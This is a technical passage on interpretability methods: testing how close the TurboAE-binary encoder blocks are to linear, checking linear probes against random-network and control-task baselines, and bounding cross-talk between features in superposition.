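The four-point rate for block 1 can be checked by hand. The block has one coefficient of size 13/16, seven of size 3/16 and 24 of size 1/16. Their fourth powers add up to (28,561 + 567 + 24)/65,536, or 0.445, and the rate is ½ plus half of that sum, or 0.722. Block 3 has four coefficients of size ½, whose fourth powers add up to ¼.

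The chance that block 1 passes 15 trials in a row is 0.722¹⁵, or about 0.8%, so 15 trials of four encodings each have a 99% chance of showing that it is nonlinear. Block 3 needs 10 trials for the same chance. Block 2 will never fail, but no number of passes proves that a function is exactly affine. After 299 passes in a row, we could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, which would put it within about 0.5% of an affine function.

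The right baseline here is 54.6%, the average score of a random five-bit function. It is above 50% because two of the three inputs sometimes agree on all five relevant bits, in which case they cancel and the trial passes whatever the function is. Although Block 3 scores only eight points above this average, fewer than 0.4% of five-bit functions score as high. About 22% of five-bit functions differ from some affine function on at most eight of the 32 inputs, so matching a linear rule on 75% of inputs is weak evidence of linear structure. Block 3 stands out because it is an affine function plus a single product of two bits, a form shared by only 9,920 of the 4.3 billion five-bit functions.

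Block 1 is unusual by either measure, since about one five-bit function in 12,000 does as well.

Random functions are a weak baseline if training itself favours parities. In *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023) trained TurboAE-binary from scratch several times. In four runs they show for block 1, at most five of the 32 coefficients accounted for 95% of the total squared weight. Parities of single bits dominated early in training, and parities of several bits dominated later.

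They also studied the training loss, using a small turbo code with ten-bit messages and a standard turbo decoder in place of the learned one. They described each encoder by its Fourier coefficients and measured the loss along straight lines between different choices of three parities. The loss had a local minimum at both ends of every line. Three copies of the strongly nonlinear function x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄, applied to different bits, did not give a local minimum. The experiment covers only the lines they tried, and a convolutional network may not be able to move along them. Still, local minima at parities could explain why training settles on them, even if the network has not rediscovered a particular code.

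### Why the measured disagreements differ slightly

The formulas imply that the nearest affine rules differ from the three blocks on 9.4%, 0% and 25% of bits. Devroye and colleagues compared whole encoded messages and measured about 10%, 1.5% and 24.3%, noting that these figures include edge effects.

Mulgund, Shekhar and colleagues, in *Evaluating interpretations of deep-learned error-correcting codes*, worked out how TurboAE encodes the ends of a message. An ordinary convolutional encoder treats the missing bits beyond the ends as zeros. TurboAE also inserts zeros at the ends of its first hidden layer, which changes the rule for the first two and last two bits of every stream. In block 2, for example, the first output is 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₃, whereas the usual parity with zeros for the missing bits is u₁ ⊕ u₃, so the two always disagree. The other three edge bits of block 2 disagree with the usual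 parity half the time.

Each edge rule in block 2 is affine, so a four-point test on any single position would pass, but the test that compares positions would detect the change of rule.

The edge formulas give the expected disagreement over a whole message. The first three rows of this table are calculated from these formulas, using the affine rules that Devroye and colleagues report.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
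|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 3 to 98 only | 9.4% | 0% | 25% |
| All 100 positions | 10.9% | 2.5% | 26.4% |
| Disagreements in positions 1 to 96, divided by 100 | 9.8% | 1.5% | 24.9% |
| Measured | about 10% | 1.5% | 24.3% |

Edge effects explain why block 2, an exact parity in the middle of the message, shows any disagreement at all. But they raise block 3's figure, so they can't explain why it is below 25%. The third row fits better. It is a guess about the scoring, but it has some support. The single-message percentages in the paper's appendix are multiples of 1/96, and the search allowed rules that use bits up to four positions ahead, which the last four positions don't have. The remaining gap for block 3 is small enough to come from the random choice of messages.

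### Finding the nearest linear rule

The test shows whether a function is close to linear but does not identify the rule. Self-correction, which *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes as the key idea behind linearity testing, can recover it. This method estimates the value of the nearest parity at x by drawing a random input r and computing f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r). The result is right unless one of the two inputs is an exception, so it is wrong with probability at most 2d, and a majority vote over many r makes an error unlikely. If x has a single 1, the vote shows whether that bit belongs to the rule.

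#### Influence heatmaps

In that last case, self-correction amounts to flipping one bit of a random message and checking whether the output changes. The bit's influence is the share of messages for which the output changes. In an affine function, every influence is 0 or 1. Devroye and colleagues estimated the influence of each of the 100 message bits on each of the 300 output bits and drew the results as a heatmap. An ordinary convolutional code without feedback gives a black-and-white staircase, and shades of grey show nonlinearity. After they undid the shuffling in block 3, TurboAE-binary's heatmap showed a staircase five bits wide in each block.

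The influences of u₁ to u₅ are:

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | u₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15/16 | 13/16 | 13/16 | 13/16 | 15/16 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Devroye and colleagues proved that each of these rows determines the function, up to complementing some inputs or the output, though they warn that influences do not determine a function in general. For block 1, XORing the function with the parity of all five bits leaves a remainder with influences 1/16, 3/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. On the five-dimensional cube whose corners are the 32 inputs, the remainder changes value along exactly 11 edges. This is possible only if the remainder takes one value on three neighbouring corners and the other value everywhere else.

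A heatmap takes little compute because each encoding gives all 300 output bits at once. Encoding 1,000 random messages, plus 100 versions of each with a different bit flipped, takes 101,000 encodings.

#### Integer programming

Devroye and colleagues also searched for the best affine rule without assuming that the encoder applies the same function everywhere. They wrote the candidate rule as unknown bits, one for each bit in a window and one for the offset, and used a solver to choose the values that minimised disagreement with the encoder on sampled messages. The solver accepts only linear constraints over the real numbers, but XOR can be written that way. For bits, a = b ⊕ c holds exactly when a + b + c ≤ 2 and none of the three exceeds the sum of the other two.

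This method can work from recorded messages and codewords, without choosing new inputs, but its results depend on which bits the window includes. A window from four bits ahead to the current bit left out u₄ and u₅. The best rules then disagreed with the encoder on 47% to 49% of bits in a sample of 100 messages, even for block 2, which is exactly linear. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that block 2 had no linear structure. With a window of ten bits, the solver found the right rules.

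The number of messages also matters. The best ten-bit rule for block 1 disagreed on only 5.2% of bits with a single message, but on 10.6% with 100 messages. The first figure is too low because the solver overfitted to that message. An exhaustive search confirmed that the solver's answers were optimal. This search is easy because a ten-bit window with an offset allows only 2,048 rules. The solver is more useful for wider windows, though its running time can also grow exponentially.

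#### Full Fourier analysis

Once a heatmap has identified the relevant bits, a researcher can evaluate the learned function on every combination of them and compute all the coefficients. The coefficient with the largest absolute value identifies the nearest affine function, and its sign gives the offset. If that absolute value is c, the learned function and the affine function disagree on (1 − c)/2 of the inputs, which for block 1 is (1 − 13/16)/2, or 3/32. Checking every combination takes 32 evaluations for five bits and 512 for the nine that TurboAE's architecture allows, but is impossible for all 100.

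#### The Goldreich–Levin algorithm

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the large coefficients even when the researcher doesn't know which bits matter. Given a threshold γ, it returns, with high probability, every parity whose coefficient is at least γ in size and none whose coefficient is below γ/2 in size. For each message bit in order, it splits each remaining group of candidate parities into those that include the bit and those that don't. It then estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each new group and discards groups whose estimate is below γ²/2. Since the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, only a few groups can remain at any stage.

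The estimates use pairs of messages that agree on all the bits not yet considered, so the algorithm never has to list the parities in a group. Its running time is polynomial in the number of bits and in 1/γ.

Devroye and colleagues tried the method in 2023 on one output bit of each block, treating the bit as a function of all 100 message bits. It returned the right parities every time, with estimated coefficients of −0.81 for block 1, 1.0 for block 2, and four between 0.498 and 0.502 in size for block 3. The smallest numbers of evaluations per estimate that worked were 200 for block 1, 25 for block 2 and 800 for block 3. A run makes many estimates, and following the groups that should survive gives totals of roughly 40,000, 5,000 and 590,000 evaluations. They had to find the thresholds by trial and error, and they call choosing them in a principled way an open question.

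The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost here | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence heatmap | Freedom to flip single bits | 101,000 encodings for all 300 output bits | The relevant bits, and signs of nonlinearity |
| Integer programming | Sampled messages and a wide enough window | Up to 2,048 rules for ten bits and an offset | One best rule |
| Full Fourier analysis | A short list of relevant bits | 32 evaluations per block | Every coefficient, including ties |
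| Goldreich–Levin | Freedom to choose inputs, and a threshold | 5,000 to 590,000 evaluations per output bit | Every parity above the threshold |

For TurboAE-binary, the best choice is a heatmap followed by full Fourier analysis. Goldreich–Levin would be worth using if each output depended on, say, 40 bits, because there would be too many input combinations to list.

### When several linear rules are equally near

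The nearest affine function to block 3 is not unique. Mulgund and colleagues list four, each of which disagrees with the block on eight of the 32 inputs:

1. u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄
2. 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄
3. 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅
4. 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅

The heatmap shows that flipping either u₃ or u₅ changes the output exactly half the time, so a vote on whether each bit belongs to the rule ends in a tie. Each of the two bits can therefore be included or left out, which gives four possible rules.

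These four rules differ substantially, since any two of them disagree on half of all inputs. On every input, exactly three of the four match the block's output. A report that named only one of them, with its 75% agreement, would be accurate but would omit that the other three fit equally well.

The integer program returned only one rule at a time, and which one depended on the sample. For block 3, it returned the first rule when given one message and the second when given ten or 100. The four rules are also not interchangeable in use. When Mulgund and colleagues substituted them for the learned encoder, one lowered the error rate and another raised it.

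Coding theory explains when such ties can occur. The list of a parity function's outputs over all inputs is a codeword of the Hadamard code. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) describes the linearity test as a check for closeness to a Hadamard codeword, and Goldreich–Levin as a decoder for corrupted ones. For five bits, the 64 affine functions give 64 codewords of length 32, and any two differ in at least 16 places. If a function differs from one codeword in fewer than eight places, no other codeword is as close. Block 1 has three exceptions, so its nearest rule is unique. Block 3 has eight exceptions, which is the smallest number at which a tie is possible.

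For functions of any number of bits, the best linear rule is guaranteed to be unique only if it disagrees with the function on fewer than a quarter of the inputs, which corresponds to a coefficient larger than ½ in size. Someone who reports a linear rule that matches a network on at most 75% of inputs should therefore look for others that match equally well. It is safer to report what all the best rules share. In block 3, they all include u₁, u₂ and u₄, and flipping any one of those bits always changes the output.

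A richer family of rules can also remove the tie. Block 3 is exactly quadratic over bits, meaning that its formula multiplies at most two bits together, so allowing quadratic rules gives it a single, exact description. Both the linearity test and Goldreich–Levin have quadratic versions. Quadratic rules don't fit block 1 any better than its affine rule does, because any two distinct quadratic functions of five bits differ on at least eight inputs. Block 1 differs from its affine rule on only three inputs, so it differs from every other quadratic rule on at least five.

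## Testing whether a linear probe has found the network's own structure

The activations inside a network are real numbers without labels, so researchers usually fit a linear probe to find a quantity among them, such as a running parity or the position of an object in a picture. A high score shows that a linear map can recover the quantity from the activations. It doesn't show whether training put the quantity there, how much of the representation the quantity takes up, or whether later layers use it.

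### Fitting and scoring a probe

Fitting a probe goes like this:

1. Run the network on many inputs with its weights frozen, and save the activations h of one layer for each input.
2. Record the true value z of the quantity for each input.
3. On part of the data, find the matrix W and offset b that bring Wh + b as close as possible to z. The usual method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.
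4. Compare Wh + b with z on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

For numerical values, researchers report R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)²/Σ(z − z̄)², where ẑ is the probe's prediction and z̄ is the average of z. On held-out inputs, R² is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the average. For categories, such as parts of speech, the probe assigns each category a score and predicts the one with the highest score, and researchers report its accuracy.

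Held-out inputs matter because a probe has many adjustable weights. If a layer has 768 activations, a linear map with an offset can usually match any labels on 769 inputs, even random labels.

A linear probe's score measures how easily a quantity can be read from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes along ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The probes' error fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last measured layer. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it, so the later layers had only made the information easier for a linear probe to read.

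### Random layers allow linear readout too

A linear probe on two random bits explains none of the variance in their XOR. Adding one ReLU neuron to the probe's inputs lets it compute XOR exactly, since x ⊕ y = x + y − 2·max(0, x + y − 1). Any other neuron also works if the sum of its outputs on 00 and 11 differs from the sum of its outputs on 01 and 10. Neurons with random weights often meet this condition, so a probe can almost certainly read XOR exactly from a wide random layer that has learned nothing.

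In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt generalize this point using a classical result about random features. Suppose a quantity is a weighted average over all the features a random layer could contain. The layer's d actual features are a random sample of these, so the expected squared error of an estimate from them shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k quantities, the error is at most kK²R²/d, where K limits the size of a single feature and R measures how complicated the quantities are. A wide enough random layer therefore allows accurate linear readout of every quantity smooth enough to be written as such an average.

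The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps relied on a complicated map to find any algorithm in any network, but here the map is linear and the complexity comes from the random layer.

We have to find by experiment how wide a layer must be in practice. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

### What each baseline excludes

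As Belinkov pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a score of 87.8 means little without a comparison. Each standard comparison rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Baseline | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The same activations, with the labels in random order | The score comes from uneven class sizes or from chance |
| A control task, with one fixed random label for each word | The probe has memorised a label for each word |
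| The same architecture with random weights | The architecture makes the quantity readable without training |
| A probe on the raw input | The quantity was readable before the network did anything |

A probe can do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech, because the same words occur in the training and test data. Shuffling the labels one by one makes memorising useless, so the probe's low score on shuffled labels doesn't show how much it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead uses a control task that gives each distinct word one random tag wherever it occurs. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

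They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

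One weakness of selectivity is its assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. A representation that identifies the word also determines the word's control label, so a high control score may reflect the representation. The paper's own method was the least selective of the probes it compared, though other evidence in the paper supported the opposite conclusion.

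High selectivity also doesn't show that training produced the structure, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word embeddings as input. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 96.6% and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. The accuracies alone would suggest that training added almost nothing, while a researcher who looked only at selectivity might conclude that the untrained network had learned grammar.

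A control has to preserve any shortcut the probe could take from the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still ranked the states better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

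Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can be misleading if the probes on both use the same fixed regularization penalty. Kutluozen and colleagues tested vision models on computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals, whose positions were given by 12 numbers. With a fixed ridge penalty, probes on the pretrained model DINOv3-B/16 had an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. The random network's activations varied much less, so its probes needed larger weights and incurred a larger penalty. When cross-validation chose the penalty separately for each case, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66.

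A linear probe on the scenes' raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, was a harder baseline to beat. Its R² of 0.995 was higher than that of a probe on any of the pretrained models. The comparison is uneven, because the pixel probe had 3,072 inputs and the DINOv3 probe had 768. Still, the positions were linearly readable before any network processed the image, so DINOv3's R² of 0.91 is no evidence that the network had to compute them.

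### Measuring how much of the representation a quantity takes up

A network could store object positions along its main directions of variation, or it could contain them as one readable pattern among thousands. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first arrangement a linear world model. In symbols, the activations f(x) for input x are

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z̃ contains the chosen quantities, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, μ is a constant, and ε is a remainder uncorrelated with z̃. The average of ‖ε‖² must be at most σ²‖W‖², so a small σ² means that the quantities account for most of the variance. They propose three diagnostics, all of which should be high if the network has such a model.

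#### Reverse predictivity

An ordinary probe predicts the quantities from the activations. Reverse predictivity measures how well the quantities predict the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and W and μ are the best linear fit. Suppose that a layer has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and that two of them are the quantities of interest. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is only 2/100, because 98% of the variance has nothing to do with the two quantities.

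The test comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared vision networks with monkeys' brains. Predictions from one monkey's brain to another's worked about equally well in both directions, but predictions between networks and brains worked better in one direction than the other.

A low reverse R² can also mean that the activations vary in more directions than a few quantities could cover. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. With r independent quantities, reverse R² cannot exceed

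C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

The ratio R²_rev/C_r gives the share of this ceiling that the quantities reach.

#### Spectral concentration

This diagnostic checks whether the quantities account for the leading principal components, regardless of how much variance each component has. After rescaling the top r components to variance 1, the researcher computes

SC = (R²₁ + … + R²_r)/r,

where R²ᵢ is the share of component i's variance that a linear map from the quantities explains.

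#### Transfer to new conditions

The researcher fits a probe under one condition and scores it under another, such as a different drawing style. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for when this works. Take a probe that separates squares from circles using only red shapes, and test it on blue ones. Let u be the difference between the average activations for blue squares and blue circles, and let α be the cosine of the angle between u and the same difference for red shapes. If the probe's scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, and the researcher recentres them for the blue shapes, then

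error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖u‖ is 4σ, the error is 2.3% when the two directions are parallel, 15.9% when α is 0.5, and 50% when they are perpendicular.

The result can also depend on whether the researcher reads the activations before or after the nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks with either of two common kinds of nonlinear function, the directions are less parallel after the function than before it. They found signs of the same effect in DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

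### The diagnostics in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on a problem with a known answer. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 random cosine functions and fed the results to small networks. They trained some networks to output the two numbers and left others with their random weights. Half of the training runs used weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. To measure transfer, they trained the probes on points near the centre of the square of possible values and tested them on points further out.

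At a width of 1,024 neurons the results were:

| | Trained with weight decay | Trained without | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² (ordinary probe) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reverse R² | 0.9935 | 0.7841 | about 0.2 |
| Spectral concentration | close to 1 | close to 1 | 0.71 |
| Transfer R² | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.892 |

Reverse predictivity distinguished all three networks, which the ordinary probe could not do. With weight decay, 99.57% of the variance lay along two directions, compared with about 25% in the untrained network. This is probably because reading a number from a direction with little variance requires large output weights, which weight decay penalizes.

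The other two diagnostics worked less well at this width. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with four neurons to 0.71 with 1,024, so a value of 0.7 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the value for an untrained network of the same size. In theory, an untrained network's reverse R² should approach zero as the width grows, but here it levelled off near 0.2.

### Results on pretrained vision models

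All six pretrained models were vision transformers, trained in three ways. Each table cell gives the pretrained model's score on the drawn scenes, then the score of the same architecture with random weights. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions after a change of drawing style.

| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
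| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
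| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training added structure, since reverse R² is at least seven times as high in every pretrained model as in its untrained version. But the positions reach at most 38% of the ceiling, so none of these models is close to a linear world model of them. In larger DINOv3 models, the positions can be read out more accurately but account for a smaller share of the variance, which makes sense if those models also represent more of everything else. CLIP's transfer score is very weak evidence, because the untrained version scored almost as high.

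Results on other image sets were less clear. On dSprites, which shows one simple shape at a time, DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse R² of 0.09, while its untrained version had 0.61. A few factors, such as position and size, cause much of the pixel variation in these images, so they also explain much of the variation in a random network's representation if it stays close to the input. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained model's score was 0.559 lower than the untrained model's. It was 0.075 higher after the researchers recoded every factor as a single scaled number, without sines and cosines for the cyclic ones.

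Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen quantities in the chosen coding, but high scores do not prove that a network has learned one. A network with low scores may still have another kind of structure. For example, suppose that a layer stores an angle z perfectly as the point (cos z, sin z) on a circle. If all angles between 0 and 2π are equally likely, the best linear map from z to the two activations explains 3/π², or 30%, of their variance. An ordinary linear probe, which predicts z from the activations, explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in z. If the researcher replaces z with the pair cos z and sin z, both scores rise to 100%.

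Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also give little weight to features that are rarely active or have small variance, even if later layers depend on them. An ordinary probe can also miss features that the network stores as directions, as in the three-colour example.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Much work on probes appeals to the linear representation hypothesis, which in its best-known form holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025 and found that its meaning varied among them. In 2024, Smith proposed the strong and weak versions below, and Park and co-authors proposed the other three.

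| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All features the network uses are linear directions | A single feature with another form |
| Weak | Some features are linear directions | Hardly anything, since a failed case need not be one of the "some" |
| Subspace | Differences between matched pairs, such as king–queen and man–woman, share a subspace | Pairs whose differences do not |
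| Measurement | A linear probe can measure the concept | A probe that fails |
| Intervention | Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept | Additions without the intended effect |

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false, because some language models place the days of the week on a circle and some recurrent networks encode a symbol's position by the size of a vector. Park and co-authors unified their three versions of the hypothesis, but only for a model's last layer, though experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

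Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim must specify the model, layer, feature, data, error measure and tolerance. The choice of feature can determine the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

They also distinguish whether a representation has formed, which probes can test, from whether the network uses it, which takes interventions to test. Formation requires only a linear map that predicts the feature within the tolerance. It does not require training, so a wide random layer can meet the condition. A claim that a network has learned a linear representation therefore still needs the baselines.

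Belinkov describes direct evidence that a network can represent a property without using it. Ravichander and co-authors trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

### Relations that language models contained but did not report

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) compared what probes could read from eight language models with the models' answers. The inputs were engineering sketches written as text, with each line, circle or point listed with its numbers. One task was to choose the relation between two elements from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. The other was to decide whether the whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or the right number.

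They scored both tasks by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each category equal weight:

| | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
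| Linear probe, pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Pretraining added 0.174 to 0.220 to the relation score but only 0.041 to 0.051 to the whole-sketch score. Without the untrained models for comparison, the whole-sketch result would look stronger. Probes with shuffled labels scored about 0.12 on relations. This control rules out chance as an explanation, but few other explanations. The decision trees show that the relations were already present in the input, and pretraining made them easier to extract with a linear map.

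Liang and colleagues then prompted the models, without examples, to choose the relation for 2,000 pairs of elements. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on these pairs, and the models' answers between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias towards certain labels raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, so this bias explains only part of the gap.

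In three of the models, they also added noise to one element's input, kept the cases where this changed the probe's prediction, and restored the element's original activations at a later point. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that those activations affect the probe's prediction, but the experiment did not measure the models' answers.

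In a further test, the researchers added the average difference between "parallel" and "no constraint" pairs to the activations, which should have pushed answers towards "parallel". At the greatest strength they tried, at most 7.0% of answers switched to "parallel", compared with up to 8.2% for random directions of the same size. The test covered only one direction for each model and layer, so a model might still use relations in a form that varies with the context.

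Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs raised the three models' scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Decision trees trained on the same pairs reached at most 0.484, so the pretrained activations were a useful starting point. But fine-tuning can change both the activations and how later layers use them, so its success does not show that the original models had the relations in a form their later layers could use. The original models may still have used the relations despite their low scores, for example to predict the next line of a sketch, which the audit did not test.

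## Comparing a learned feature code with a random one

A probe tests whether one quantity is readable. A researcher can also measure how well a whole feature code suits linear readout, by comparing the interference between its features with the minimum possible for any code of the same size. The researcher needs to repeat the measurement on a random code before treating a result near this minimum as evidence that training arranged the features carefully, just as probe results need to be compared with those from untrained networks.

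### Why some cross-talk is unavoidable

Suppose a layer of d activations holds F > d features in superposition, and feature j has the direction wⱼ. If a linear readout of feature i has the weights gᵢ, each unit of feature j contributes Mᵢⱼ = gᵢ · wⱼ to the reading. In a perfect readout, Mᵢᵢ would be 1 for every feature, and the entries with i ≠ j, which are the cross-talk, would all be 0.

A perfect M would be the F-by-F identity matrix, which has rank F. But all F readings come from the same d activations, so the rank of M is at most d, and some cross-talk must remain.

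The same reasoning gives a minimum. Take the case where every direction has length 1 and serves as its own readout, so that M is symmetric. The eigenvalues of M add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is F, and at most d of them are nonzero. Their squares therefore add up to at least F²/d, the value when all d are equal. This total is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in M. The diagonal accounts for F of it, which leaves at least F²/d − F for the other F(F − 1) entries, so

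average squared cross-talk ≥ (F − d)/(d(F − 1)).

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove this for every linear readout in which each feature's own reading is 1. Without that condition, a readout could reduce its cross-talk just by shrinking all its weights. When they dropped the condition in one experiment, gradient descent did this, and in 25 of 36 runs at least one feature's own reading became too small to rescale.

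When F is many times larger than d, the bound is close to 1/d. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, typical cross-talk is at least 1.5% of a feature's own signal. The bound applies only to linear readouts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that, if the directions meet certain conditions, a decoder that searches for the few active features can recover k active features exactly from a number of activations proportional to k log(F/k).

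### Why closeness to the bound looked like a sign of learning

If each direction serves as its own readout, the bound is reached only by tight frames, which are sets of unit vectors that cover all directions in the space equally. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that tight frames also optimise another proposed measure of a code's capacity for superposition. A network whose features come close to the bound therefore seems to have learned an efficient arrangement.

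Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions and restore them. Among the features with the longest vectors, the average squared overlap (the squared inner product after rescaling the vectors to length 1) closely matched the bound. They took this as a sign that these features were moving towards a nearly perpendicular arrangement. In the output matrices of four families of language models, the average squared overlap was roughly 1/d.

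Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Liu and colleagues expected about d²/2 features to have long directions, which is about 760 when d is 39. The average overlap of that many random directions would be within about 5% of the bound, so the average overlap of the learned directions is weak evidence that training arranged them.

They also measured the variance of the overlaps, which is zero when all the angles are equal. In most of the small networks, the variance was much lower than among random directions, which is better evidence of learned structure. The exceptions were mainly networks whose features differed greatly in frequency. Their main argument, that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/d because the overlaps do, doesn't depend on whether the overlaps are learned.

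### Leverage in two small codes

Two codes, each with three features in two dimensions, illustrate what a code's distance from the bound measures. The bound for both is (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = 1/4.

| | Three vectors at 120 degrees | One vector at right angles to two identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) |
| Cross-talk with the best readout | −1/2 for every pair | 1 for the identical pair, 0 for the others |
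| Average squared cross-talk | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Relative to the bound | 1 | 4/3 |
| Leverages | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The leverage of a feature is, roughly, the share of a dimension it has to itself. It is defined as hᵢ = wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ, where S is the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over all the features. In the second code, one vector points along the first axis and two along the second, so S is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

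The smallest total squared cross-talk that any linear readout of feature i can have is 1/hᵢ − 1. This is 0 for the vector that has a dimension to itself and 1 for each of the identical vectors. Adding these minimums over all the features and dividing by the smallest total that the bound allows gives the ratio in the table:

R = d/(F(F − d)) × (1/h₁ + … + 1/h_F − F).

For the second code, R = 2/3 × (1 + 2 + 2 − 3) = 4/3. The leverages of any code that spans the space add up to d, so one feature can gain leverage only if others lose it. Since 1/h rises increasingly fast as h falls, moving away from equal leverages increases the sum of 1/h. R is 1 only if every leverage equals d/F, and it grows as the leverages become more uneven, especially if some are very small.

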